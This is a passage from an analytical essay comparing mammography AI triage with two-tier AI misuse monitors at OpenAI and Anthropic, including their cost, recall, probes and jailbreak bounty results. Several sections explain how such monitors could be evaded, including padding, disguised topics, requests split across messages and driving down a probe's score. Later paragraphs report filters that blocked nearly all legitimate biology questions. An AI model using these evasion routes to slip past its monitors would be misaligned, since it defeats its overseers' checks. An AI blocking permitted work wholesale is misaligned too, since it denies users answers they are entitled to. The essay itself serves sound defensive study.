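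The Norwegian data allow a full calculation, because they include the cancers that radiologists missed. At the 70% threshold, the software would have approved 732 of the 7,789 cancers, or 9.4%. But the radiologists had themselves missed 625 of those 732, or about 85%, which doctors diagnosed later as interval cancers. The formula from Sun and colleagues gives:

extra error = 9.4% × (100% − 85%) ≈ 1.4%

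Sensitivity would fall from 76.7% to 75.3%. For comparison, the invented AI monitor missed an extra 4.5 harmful exchanges in 100 before attackers adapted, and an extra 54 afterwards. Missing 1.4 more cancers in 100 to reduce the reading by 70% is worthwhile if the radiologists spend the freed time on something that finds more cancers than that, but not if the programme just keeps the money saved.

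The rate of missed cancers rises steeply with the approval threshold. In Norway, raising approval from 50% to 70% misses one more cancer for about every 2,400 additional unread images, while raising it from 80% to 90% misses one for every 460.

Some of the software's mistakes would also be hard to explain to a patient. In 12 of the 107 cancers it would have approved at the 70% threshold, both radiologists had independently rated the image as at least moderately suspicious. Cases that a low-compute tier wrongly scores low aren't always difficult for an expert.

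### Why approval is easier to defend here

Tumours don't adapt when the software misses one, so its miss rate on last year's cancers is a reasonable forecast for next year's. By contrast, the Hotmail filters' miss rates on ordinary spam were of little use for predicting how much padded spam they would miss.

Missed cancers also show up later, because a woman whose cancer grows will usually notice symptoms and see a doctor. Her diagnosis goes into a cancer registry, which researchers can match with her earlier mammogram. This way of counting misses doesn't depend on the judgment of the software or the radiologists who cleared her. Without the registry, breast screening would have the same difficulty measuring its misses as an AI company. At the Norwegian 70% threshold, only about one approved image in 6,700 contains a cancer that radiologists would have found, so a random audit of 1% of approvals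 would find about one such cancer.

Interval cancers are still an imperfect measure. According to Lång and colleagues, only 20–30% of them showed highly suspicious signs when researchers re-examined the previous mammogram. Others may have been invisible or absent at that screening. A slow-growing tumour that the software misses may also go unnoticed until the next screening and so never count as an interval cancer. Because the results take years, the Swedish researchers planned a safety check after 80,000 women, when they could have stopped the trial if detection had dropped to 3 cancers per 1,000 women. Detection was 6.1 per 1,000.

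Old images remain relevant, so a programme can use them to choose its threshold before the software approves anything. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* tested thresholds this way in 2019 on 2,652 examinations. One threshold cut the reading by 47% but excluded 7% of cancers, and a more cautious one cut it by 17% and excluded 1%. The Norwegian figures look much better, though the two tests used different software and very different collections of images. The Swedish researchers are also keeping their trial's mammograms so that they can test new versions of the software against known outcomes, which is important because suppliers change their products often. Vara's maker updated the AI models three times during the German study.

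### New scanners, other populations and trusting readers

A threshold may not transfer from one screening programme to another. The Swedish and Spanish trials used the same version of Transpara, but 76% of examinations in the Swedish trial scored 7 or less, compared with 62% in the Spanish trial. The Swedish trial included women from the age of 40 and the Spanish one from 50, which may explain part of the gap. A programme that copied its threshold from another country would not know in advance what share of examinations its software would approve.

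Scanners can have a larger effect. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, describes a British programme in which the supplier's threshold would have recalled 48.3% of women. Local calibration reduced this to 13.0%, and an upgrade to the scanners' software roughly tripled the rate. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* explains that most AI products work on images the scanner has already processed for the human eye. A change in that processing can therefore change the scores.

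The British fault was easy to notice because recalls tripled. An upgrade that lowered the scores instead would be harder to notice, because the clinic would see a lighter workload while the software approved more images, some of them with cancer. A programme therefore needs an alarm for a sudden rise in approvals as well as in flags.

Testing on past images doesn't remove this risk. Google's mammography software did well on 115,973 past examinations from Britain's National Health Service, but needed a new threshold when 12 sites ran it on current patients. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports no systematic differences between demographic groups, which is reassuring. The Swedish trial couldn't check for differences between ethnic groups because it didn't record ethnicity. It also used only one make of scanner.

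Radiologists may also come to rely on the software's score. In Germany, they spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those with no tag or alert. When at least one reader used the AI viewer, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 normal-tagged examinations. When neither reader used it, they found 25 among 107,164, nearly twice the rate. This is weak evidence that the tag made them less careful, because the cancer counts are small and the radiologists chose when to use the viewer. Still, the difference is what one would expect if they relied on the tag, so even under a rule that a person must read every image, the software may in practice be approving some of them.

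The Swedish researchers told readers the score, hoping to make them more alert to high-risk images and less likely to raise false alarms on low-risk ones. Readers didn't simply follow it, since they recalled only 38.9% of the women in the software's highest-risk group. Lång and colleagues still warn that over-reliance could grow once people believe the software is safe.

The Spanish researchers quoted in Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* want automatic checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the software before any clinic stops reading low-risk images. In their trial, the images the software approved still went through full double reading, so the results show what the software would miss but not how a clinic would cope without double reading.

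### What a monitor for AI misuse lacks

An AI company can copy some of this. It can test thresholds on past exchanges, watch for sudden changes in the approval rate, and recalibrate before releasing a new model, which is like a clinic getting a new scanner. It has an advantage over a clinic because it decides when the model changes.

But past exchanges contain only past attacks, so a threshold that misses 2% of last month's harmful requests may miss most of next month's if attackers have found a wording that scores low. The labels are also less reliable than in mammography. A biopsy can settle whether a woman has cancer, while the label on a past exchange often comes only from a stronger model or a reviewer, and either may have been fooled too.

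The company also can't count on its users to cooperate as patients do. In the interim Swedish results, about a quarter of the recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9 followed symptoms that the women had reported themselves. Screening therefore has a second source of evidence that doesn't depend on the image. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack will use any second source of evidence to mislead the monitor.

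Most importantly, no registry records the harm that follows from an approved exchange. The victim of a cyberattack usually can't tell whether the attacker used a chatbot, let alone which one. Planted test items and random audits give the company some information about misses, but not about what attackers achieved. The nearest thing to an interval cancer is an account that the company later links to an attack, through a police inquiry or its own investigation. If the company has kept the records, it can then count how many of that account's exchanges the cheap tier approved. This would be well worth doing, although it would leave out attackers nobody traced.

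## OpenAI's biology monitor: a first tier that asks only about the topic

The mammography software and the radiologists both looked for signs of cancer. In OpenAI's monitor for biological misuse, by contrast, the first tier decides only whether a text is about biology, and the second tier decides whether OpenAI's rules allow it.

In April 2025, OpenAI put a reasoning monitor (a language model that works through a case before judging it) on its models o3 and o4-mini. TechCrunch's *OpenAI’s latest AI models have a new safeguard to prevent biorisks* reports a 98.7% success rate in tests. OpenAI still wanted human monitoring, because users may try new prompts after being blocked. The two-tier design appears in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a safety report released that July with an agent that can browse the web and run code. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could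 help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it took the precautions it had planned for a model that could.

### Three requests and who approves them

The first tier is a small, fast classifier. If it judges that a text isn't about biology, the text goes through. Otherwise the text goes to a reasoning model, which sorts it into one of three categories or none. "Weaponization" covers help that has almost no legitimate use. "High risk dual use" covers practical help with making or altering a self-replicating biological agent, even for a vaccine. "Low risk dual use" covers general scientific explanations. The monitor runs on all of the agent's traffic, checking the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer.

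Suppose someone asks for a packing list for a week in Norway. The first-tier classifier finds no biology in the message and approves it. The agent then looks up the weather and writes the list, and the classifier approves those steps too, so the reasoning model never runs.

Suppose a user asks why some vaccines need boosters. The classifier escalates the question because it checks only whether the topic is biology, not whether the question is harmful. The reasoning model identifies the question as a request for a general explanation and approves it. If the classifier had misclassified the question as unrelated to biology, it would have approved it without escalating, and no harm would have followed.

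A third person asks for help with a biological weapon. OpenAI trained the agent to refuse, but the monitor is there in case it doesn't. The classifier should escalate the request and the answer, and the reasoning model should then block them. The classifier can't block anything, but it can approve the request by mistake if it doesn't recognise the topic. A harmful exchange avoids review by the reasoning model only if the classifier makes this mistake about every part of it, including the answer.

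### The figures OpenAI has published

OpenAI reports recall, which is the share of relevant items that a tier catches (100% minus the miss rate). In 2025 it also reported precision, which is the share of flagged items that are relevant.

| System card | What OpenAI tested | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Topic classifier, at finding biology | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Reasoning model, at finding forbidden biology | 83.8% | 64.7% |
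| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Both tiers together, biology | 94.8% | not given |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Both tiers together, cybersecurity | 80.6% | not given |

The two rows for 2025 come from different tests. OpenAI tested the classifier on a sample that resembled ordinary traffic, and chose a threshold that would catch at least 95% of the biology in it. It tested the reasoning model on hard cases that biology experts had labelled, including jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) that an earlier version had missed. So the reasoning model probably does better than 83.8% on everyday harmful requests.

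The 96% comes from a test with synthetic labels, which presumably means that another model labeled which texts were about biology. If a disguised text got past that model as well as the classifier, the test would have counted it as off topic rather than as a miss. The figure also covers all biology, nearly all of it harmless. The classifier's miss rate on harmful biology would be more useful, but OpenAI doesn't report it.

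If that rate were also 4%, letting the classifier approve inputs would add about 3.4 misses per 100 harmful requests (4% × 83.8%) under the formula from Sun and colleagues, slightly fewer than the 4.5 in the worked example. The true figure could be far lower, because an open request for a weapon is unmistakably about biology, or far higher for people who hide the topic.

The 2025 card doesn't give the share of traffic that reaches the reasoning model, but recall and precision are enough to relate it to the amount of biology in the traffic:

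escalated share = biology's share × 0.960 ÷ 0.737 ≈ 1.3 × biology's share

If we guess that 2% of traffic is about biology, the classifier would escalate 2.6% of all traffic. At the prices in the worked example, the monitor would cost 3.6 million units, compared with 100 million for running the strong tier on everything. The low precision hardly matters here, because a wrongly escalated question about gardening only goes through one extra check and the user still gets an answer.

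### The reasoning model and its cost

OpenAI internally calls its reasoning monitor Safety Reasoner. It describes how the monitor is used in its introduction to gpt-oss-safeguard, a related model released for other developers. For biology and self-harm, small, high-recall classifiers select content on those topics, and Safety Reasoner then reviews it. In some recent launches, OpenAI had used as much as 16% of total compute for safety reasoning. That figure isn't for the biology monitor alone, since Safety Reasoner also checks generated images and video, but it helps explain why OpenAI wouldn't want to run the model on unrelated inputs such as packing lists.

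Safety Reasoner uses more compute than a classifier, but OpenAI can change the policy it applies faster than it could retrain a classifier, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. New models often launch with a strict policy, which OpenAI adjusts as it learns how people use them. Safety Reasoner may not always be more accurate, though. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard, whose scores are close to Safety Reasoner's. On two tests of general harmful content, Safety Reasoner had F1 scores of 82.8% and 81.3%, and gpt-oss-safeguard had 82.9% and 79.3%.

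A topic filter suits this way of working because OpenAI can move the line between allowed and forbidden biology without retraining the first tier. The same texts are about biology wherever the line is. OpenAI can also use the same filter for vetted scientists, even though it allows them more than it allows the public.

### What changed by late 2026

OpenAI reused both tiers for GPT-5 in August 2025 and reprinted the figures without retesting the tiers. In December, OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) described the safety approach for GPT-5.2 as largely the same. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) described new protections against cyberattacks for a general-purpose model.

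By July 2026, the same two-tier monitor covered both subjects. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the first tier for the two larger models in that family now has two kinds of topic classifier: an updated version of the older classifier and a probe. If any classifier flags a text, it goes to the reasoning model. As with the paired malware detectors, this should reduce misses but increase escalations. The smallest model, Luna, has only the older kind of classifier.

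OpenAI also uses probes during generation in higher-risk cases. If the activations suggest that the model may be about to write something harmful, the system pauses the output while a separate check runs, then either blocks the answer or resumes. This probe tests for harm directly, but it still can't block an answer on its own. One drawback is that the pause can show a user that the probe was triggered.

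The July 2026 card gives less detail about accuracy than the 2025 cards did. It reports recall for the two tiers together, but not precision or the first tier's own recall. An outsider can no longer estimate how much the classifier escalates or tell which tier caused a miss. The 94.8% figure also doesn't show that the biology monitor has improved since 2025, because OpenAI built a new test set from borderline cases in real traffic, conversations from its investigations team, and synthetic examples.

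In the new figures for biology, the monitor's recall was 87.7% on prompts, 89.7% on the model's answers and 94.8% overall. OpenAI doesn't define "overall", but it probably means that the monitor flagged at least one of the two. If the misses were unrelated, only about 12.3% × 10.3% = 1.3% of harmful exchanges would escape both checks, but 5.2% did. For cybersecurity, the same calculation predicts 5.1%, but 19.4% escaped. A harmful exchange that gets past one check is therefore much more likely than average to get past the other. Checking the answer as well as the prompt is still worthwhile, but it is a weaker safeguard than the path of the third request suggests.

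OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes the same two tiers and again reports on them as one system. In an outside test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the largest GPT-5.6 model. The share of harmless requests that failed also rose, from 1% to 4.7%, which is a lot if they resemble what biologists normally ask. These results count the model's own refusals as well as the monitor's blocks, so most of the gain in refusing the requests it should refuse may come from better training of the model.

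### Why the topic is a good thing to filter on

Whether a request is harmful depends on how much practical detail it asks for, what the user already knows and what they intend to do. People with doctorates in biology disagree about which requests are harmful. It is usually obvious when a request is about biology, so a small classifier can identify these requests well at a threshold that misses few of them.

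A topic classifier's mistakes also do less damage, even if its miss rate on borderline cases is fairly high, because those cases are requests about subjects like cooking, gardening or health insurance, which are far from weapons. When a classifier screens for harm instead, its borderline cases are close to the line between allowed and forbidden, and it will approve some that are just over it. The mammography software had a similar problem, because the images it scored just under the threshold were by definition the most suspicious of those it approved.

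A user who claims to be writing a safety manual may lower a harm score, but the request is still about biology, so a topic filter still sends it to the reasoning model, which can judge the claim. Padding is a greater risk, because a long message with one paragraph of biology may look off topic on average, as padded spam looked legitimate to the Hotmail filters. Scoring the message in pieces would help, though OpenAI doesn't say whether its classifier does this.

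### Disguised topics and divided requests

A topic filter fails when a harmful request looks off topic, because the classifier then approves it. Disguising a request this way is somewhat difficult, because the main model still has to understand it and give a useful answer that also looks off topic, since the classifier checks the answer too. But a large model can understand far more than a small classifier can, and the gap may widen as large models improve. Probes are promising because if the main model has recognised the biology behind the disguise, its activations may show it. OpenAI doesn't publish a figure for disguised requests, so we can't tell how well this works.

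Someone can also spread a harmful request over several messages. If each part is still recognisably about biology, the classifier escalates all of them, so any failure occurs in the reasoning model, which may find each part harmless by itself. The first tier is at fault only when the parts look off topic. In the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI lists extracting information gradually in this way among its remaining risks, but considers the risk low because novices gained little from the agent in a test. They scored 50.5% on one quiz with the agent and 44.7% without it, and on another they scored 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it. This is weak evidence that the risk is low, because each quiz took an hour and OpenAI expects a real attacker to need weeks or months.

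The length of such a project does help the defender in another way. Suppose an attacker needs 50 harmful answers and has a disguise that gets past the classifier 95% of the time. The reasoning model would receive about one request in 20 and catch 83.8% of those. By the random-audit formula, the chance of catching the attacker at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.838)⁵⁰, or about 88%. The real chance is lower, because a disguise that works on one request will often work on the next. As with random audits, OpenAI also has to act against the account. When it ran two days of its own testers' traffic through its enforcement process in 2025, every active tester was queued for human review, and staff banned their accounts.

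By 2026 OpenAI had also added systems that look for patterns across conversations, and Astra's monitors take in more context for accounts OpenAI considers high-risk. Both are sensible responses to requests split into parts, but the first tier can still approve an ordinary account's messages one at a time.

### When the topic is too broad

Biology works well as a filter because few people ask about it. Software is a much larger share of AI use. Suppose 40% of a company's traffic concerns software, and a software classifier has the same recall and precision as OpenAI's biology classifier. It would escalate about 52% of all traffic, and the monitor in the worked example would use 53 million units. That saves about half of what checking everything would use, compared with 96% for the biology filter. If software made up more than about 76% of the traffic, as it might for a coding assistant, the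 first tier would save nothing.

The company could narrow the topic from software to cybersecurity. But ordinary programmers also work on passwords, permissions and bugs that an attacker could use, so the boundary of the narrower topic is unclear and harmful requests are much closer to it. OpenAI may already go further and judge risk as well as topic. Its GPT-5.6 card describes a first tier that judges only the topic, but a summary in the same card describes the system as escalating "higher-risk cyber content", which suggests some judgment of risk.

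Recall is noticeably lower for cybersecurity than for biology, at 80.6% against 94.8%, although the test sets differ. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also found universal jailbreaks (ones that work on many different requests) for cybersecurity in every round of testing on GPT-5.6, often within hours. Its testers could see the classifiers' labels and the reasoning model's chain of thought, which real attackers can't. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks they reported, but the institute expected to find more like them. For Astra, four private testing companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. None of these results separates the topic classifier's misses from the reasoning model's, so they can't show whether the broader topic explains the worse results for cybersecurity.

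A company that mainly worries about cyberattacks therefore has a stronger reason to let its first tier look for harm directly, as Anthropic's does. That tier would escalate far fewer harmless programming requests, but it would have to make the difficult judgment that OpenAI's biology filter avoids.

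## Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers: a cheap probe that escalates

Anthropic gives its first tier the harder job of looking for harm directly. In the version it tried on live traffic in December 2025, that tier was a probe that could escalate an exchange but not block it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and approved the other 94.5%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), explains how the company arrived at this design. The paper compares four monitors meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The name refers to a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what is allowed, which a language model uses to write the training examples.

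### Reading the whole exchange

The first of the four monitors follows a design from 2025, in which one classifier reads the user's prompt and a smaller one reads Claude's answer. According to Anthropic, the original version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. But it increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%, and Claude refused 0.38% more of harmless queries.

This design can miss harmful exchanges because a prompt and an answer that are plainly harmful together can each look harmless when a classifier reads them separately. Attacks that exploit this tend to make Claude less capable. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack of this general type and to 49% under another. The difference worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces Claude's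 capability less.

Anthropic reports that government testers found a universal jailbreak of its earlier classifiers, and that it responded by restructuring its safeguards instead of patching that one attack.

The second monitor replaces both classifiers with a single "exchange classifier". It checks the prompt first, then checks the answer together with the prompt, in small batches as Claude writes it. It uses 50% more compute than the two classifiers did because a larger model now checks the answers. The other two monitors use the same method but are designed to need less compute.

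| Monitor | How it checks an exchange | Cost (old pair = 100) | Live traffic blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | One reads the prompt, one the answer | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | One reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade | A small one reads everything and escalates about 10% to a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system | A probe scores everything and escalates about 5.5% to a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

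### A first tier that takes most of the money

Both tiers of the cascade are exchange classifiers. The second is a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model, and the first is about a third of its size and price. A false alarm in the first tier only leads to a second check, so Cunningham and colleagues could set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal collections. The first tier escalates about 10% of traffic, all of which would be blocked if it could block exchanges on its own. The full cascade blocks 0.036% of traffic, or about one in 280 of the escalated exchanges.

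If the second tier costs 1 unit per exchange it reads, the average cost of the cascade is:

- first tier: 0.333 × 100% of traffic = 0.333
- second tier: 1 × 10% of traffic = 0.100
- total: 0.433

The first tier therefore accounts for 0.333 ÷ 0.433 = 77% of the compute. It accounts for only a sixth in the worked example, where it uses a hundredth as much compute per input as the strong tier.

The company therefore saves little by approving more inputs at the first tier. Halving the escalated share to 5% would cut the cost of the cascade by only 12%, and doubling it to 20% would add 23%. A company whose first tier is this expensive might as well escalate generously.

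Cunningham and colleagues report that the cascade uses 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but much of that saving comes from newer models and faster software. The new second tier, run alone on all traffic, already used 3 times less, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade itself. (The figures above imply 2.3, but "a third" and "10%" are rounded.) Letting a tier approve 90% of the traffic therefore saved about half of the compute, whereas the cascade in the worked example saves 94%.

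### How the probe scores an answer while Claude writes it

The production system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe. For each token (a word or piece of a word), Claude computes activations in all of its layers. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score of a token = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations, and b is a constant. This is the same sum that the maximum entropy spam filter used, with activations instead of words. The higher the score, the more likely the exchange is to be harmful.

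The probe adds almost no compute, because Claude calculates the activations anyway. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with Google's open Gemma 3 models. A probe on all layers of the 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

A single token can score high for innocent reasons, such as the name of a poison in a crime novel. During training, the probe therefore uses the average of the last 16 scores. If fifteen tokens score −2 and one scores +8, the average is about −1.4, which still looks harmless. If all sixteen score +1, the average is +1, which doesn't. In use, a running average does the same job and needs to store only one number:

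new average = α × latest score + (1 − α) × previous average

The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the average forgets earlier tokens.

A second difficulty in training is that each label covers a whole exchange. Suppose two conversations open with the same chemistry question, and only one goes on to weapons. Ordinary training would push the probe's estimate for the shared opening towards a 50% chance of harm, even though the question is harmless.

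Cunningham and colleagues solve this by weighting each token in proportion to e^z, where z is its smoothed score. A token at −4 gets about 1/400 of the weight of a token at +2, since e⁻⁶ ≈ 0.0025. The probe can therefore score the opening of a conversation as harmless with almost no penalty, even if the conversation later turns harmful. In a harmless conversation, the highest-scoring token gets the most weight, so training penalises the high scores that would interrupt an honest user.

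The running average also helps against padding. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested several monitors that need little compute. One probe averaged the activations over the whole prompt, so harmless text in long prompts diluted the signal from the dangerous part, and the probe did worse than the smallest language model they tested. Another used the highest value that a running average reached anywhere in the prompt, and it performed about as well as a classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model.

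Taking the highest value resembles the any-segment rule for spam, because harmless text elsewhere in the prompt can't dilute a high score. But the probe lacks the guarantee of a one-way classifier. A token's activations depend on the text before it, so added text can still change the scores of later tokens.

Cunningham, Wei and their colleagues tested their probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get help with weapons. No classifier had been trained on any exchanges from these people. Each classifier was allowed to flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. With the probe alone, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe did better than the cascade's first tier and almost as well as its second, which requires far more compute.

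However, the probe flagged more harmless science questions than the classifiers did. In a tier that only escalates, these false positives mainly increase the number of inputs the second tier has to check.

### What nearly free screening buys

The probe uses almost no compute, so the second tier accounts for nearly all of the total. The second tier handles 5.5% of traffic, which brings the average to 0.055 units per exchange, compared with 0.433 for the cascade. This is a 7.9-fold reduction, consistent with the reported factor of 8. Multiplying it by the earlier factor of 5.4 gives a total reduction of 43 times, close to the reported "approximately 40x".

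Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to the compute for Claude Opus 4 traffic. If the second tier had to read everything, it would add about 1% ÷ 0.055 = 18%. Letting the probe approve exchanges therefore saves compute equal to about 17% of what the model uses, which is a good reason to allow it.

It also allows more caution for little extra compute. Escalating 11% of traffic instead of 5.5% would raise the added compute from about 1% to 2%. A random audit of 1% of the approved exchanges would add less than 0.2%. The paper doesn't report the probe's own miss rate at its production threshold, so we don't know how many misses either measure would catch.

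Out of a million exchanges, the probe sends 55,000 to the second tier, and the system blocks 500. If the probe had to block exchanges by itself, it could flag only 500 without interrupting more users. Escalating lets it flag 110 times as many, so an attacker has to make a request look far more innocent to avoid a second check.

The 0.05% comes from a month-long "shadow deployment" on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the system scored real traffic without acting on it. Anthropic correctly calls this an 87% drop from the original classifiers, which blocked 0.38%, but it is only about a third lower than the 0.073% that the paper's own version of the old design blocked. The production system also blocks slightly more than the cascade did. None of these rates would bother many users.

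### A second tier that can't clear an exchange alone

When the probe escalates an exchange, the system combines both tiers' scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The second-tier classifier therefore can't clear an exchange on its score alone. Suppose the system blocks anything with a final score above 0 (Anthropic doesn't publish the real threshold). If the probe gives an exchange +2 and the classifier gives it −2, the final score is 1.1 − 0.9 = +0.2, and the system blocks it. The classifier's score would have to be below about −2.4 for the exchange to pass.

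Cunningham and colleagues combine the probe's and the classifier's scores because the two tend to make different mistakes. On the 7,000 attacks, averaging the two worked much better than using either alone, and better than averaging two separate classifiers. They chose the weights using the same attacks they tested on, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

Averaging has a drawback, though. The probe escalates far more exchanges than the system blocks, so it will sometimes escalate one that it scores as probably harmless. Suppose the probe gives such an exchange −2 and the classifier gives it +2. The final score is −1.1 + 0.9 = −0.2, so the system approves an exchange that the classifier alone would have blocked. An attacker who finds a way to lower the probe's score therefore makes escalation less likely and also lowers the final score if the exchange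 is escalated anyway.

The paired malware detectors avoided this by flagging a file if either detector flagged it. Anthropic could apply the same rule to escalated exchanges, with higher thresholds, and would need no extra compute because both scores already exist. The rule would not cover exchanges that the probe never escalates.

### The warning in the 2025 study

The earlier study had already discussed mixing the first tier's score into the second's, and suggested letting the first tier sort inputs into harmless, harmful and uncertain, as Google's probes for Gemini do. Its simpler cascade, which escalated every input that scored above one threshold, cut the compute needed to run the largest classifier by more than a factor of ten without a significant loss of accuracy.

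In some settings, the cascade was slightly more accurate than the largest classifier alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think the first tier was approving many harmless prompts that the largest classifier would have wrongly flagged, and few harmful ones that it would have caught. This is the exception described earlier to Sun and colleagues' rule: the first tier is more accurate than the strong one on the inputs it decides.

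They warned that attackers might be able to undo this advantage. If someone can make the weak model classify a prompt as safe with high confidence, "it will never be seen by the stronger model". Their attack examples came from people trying to beat other classifiers, so nobody had yet tried to fool these probes. They also thought probes might hold up worse than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because a probe is built into the model being attacked.

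Anthropic argues the opposite in its January 2026 summary, saying that probes are harder to fool because manipulating a model's internal representations is much harder than tricking it into a bad answer. Both arguments are plausible, but the bounty programme is better evidence than either because its testers attacked the finished systems.

### How few successful attacks there were

Anthropic offered outside testers up to $35,000 to find universal jailbreaks. Each tester got eight questions about weapons and had to find one method that made Claude answer them. An attack counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give.

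If successful attacks occur independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. The last column of the table gives the range of true rates compatible with each count under this assumption.

| Monitor | High-risk attacks | Test queries | Attacks per 1,000 queries | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010–0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001–0.032 |
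| Cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003–0.021 |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001–0.028 |

Two attacks and five attacks are far too few to support Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that the cascade is about as robust as the single exchange classifier. They base this on the two rates being almost identical, but the cascade's true rate could be anywhere from about a sixth of the single classifier's to ten times as high. Anthropic would need nearly 3 million test queries on each to have a good chance of noticing that one was twice as easy to break.

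The production system's record is just as hard to interpret. If the system were exactly as easy to break as the cascade, 198,000 queries would yield 1.7 high-risk attacks on average, with a 48% chance of one or none. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the new system is safer.

The figures give some support to reading the whole exchange. The three newer monitors that do so together had 8 high-risk attacks in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. If the true rates were equal, a result at least this favourable to the newer monitors would occur about 4.5% of the time.

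The test conditions also changed. Before testing the cascade, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers the old ones to practise on, raised the top reward, and paid less for attacks that answered only some of the questions. The practice and the higher top reward probably made the later monitors look weaker, while the lower rewards for partial success may have made them look stronger. The monitors also guarded different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much.

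Even the number of queries is an uncertain measure of effort. The production system's testers worked an estimated 1,736 hours, which works out to 114 queries an hour, so they presumably used scripts to send many of the queries. A tester who sends a hundred variants of one idea lowers the measured rate without testing the monitor much harder.

The cascade looks worse when measured by how long attacks took to find. Testers estimated that they needed an average of 33 hours to find each high-risk attack on it, while the only universal attack on the single classifier took 100 hours. These aren't quite the same measure, since a high-risk attack doesn't have to answer all eight questions. But Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the cascade's average was lower than the single classifier's.

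According to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks of the cascade. They needed substantial effort and automated tools, but a determined attacker could have both. The paper doesn't report whether the same experts spent as long on the other monitors. "No universal jailbreak" in the bounty results means only that the bounty testers didn't find one, and the same caution should apply to the production system.

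The single high-risk attack on the production system took 30 hours, which Cunningham and colleagues point out is the longest time to a first success for any of the four systems. With only one attack, though, the fastest time is that attack's time, whereas the fastest of 13 attacks will usually be much shorter than their average.

We don't know how many of the successful attacks the first tier approved without escalating, and that number matters for deciding which tier should approve inputs. The cascade's second tier is also newer than the single classifier, so improvements in it may have offset attacks that the first tier let through. Anthropic could tell these effects apart by running the second tier on every successful attack that the first tier approved. If the second tier catches most of them, the first tier should escalate more. If it misses them too, Anthropic should improve the second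 tier instead.

The bounty also provides little evidence about people who need only one answer, because an attack that gets five or fewer of the eight questions answered doesn't count as high-risk.

### Anthropic's filters in 2026

By mid-2026, Anthropic had made blocking less disruptive for users. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company's June launch announcement, explains that when Fable 5's filters flag a request, a less capable model answers it. Users then get a weaker answer after a false alarm instead of no answer, so the company can accept more false alarms. At launch, the filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% of queries above, since a session can contain many queries and Fable's filters cover more subjects.

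In a post on Fable 5's cybersecurity filters, Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that it blocks as a precaution. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and Fable 5's margin is larger than earlier models' margins. The final decision therefore follows the same principle as the probe's decision to escalate, in that the monitor needs strong evidence that an input is harmless before approving it.

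The margin for biology was so wide that Fable 5 initially blocked almost all questions on the subject. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a rewritten constitution and a retrained classifier cut these blocks by about 85% in August. Neither post says whether Fable's filters use the same two tiers as the 2025 system.

Fable 5.2 followed in November, with about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early tests, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Blocks fell by about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology, and Anthropic says the filters are as robust as before. That is quite possible if the filters have become better at distinguishing harmless requests from harmful ones. But a company can count blocks within days of a release, while a rise in missed harmful requests may take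 months to show up, or may never do so.

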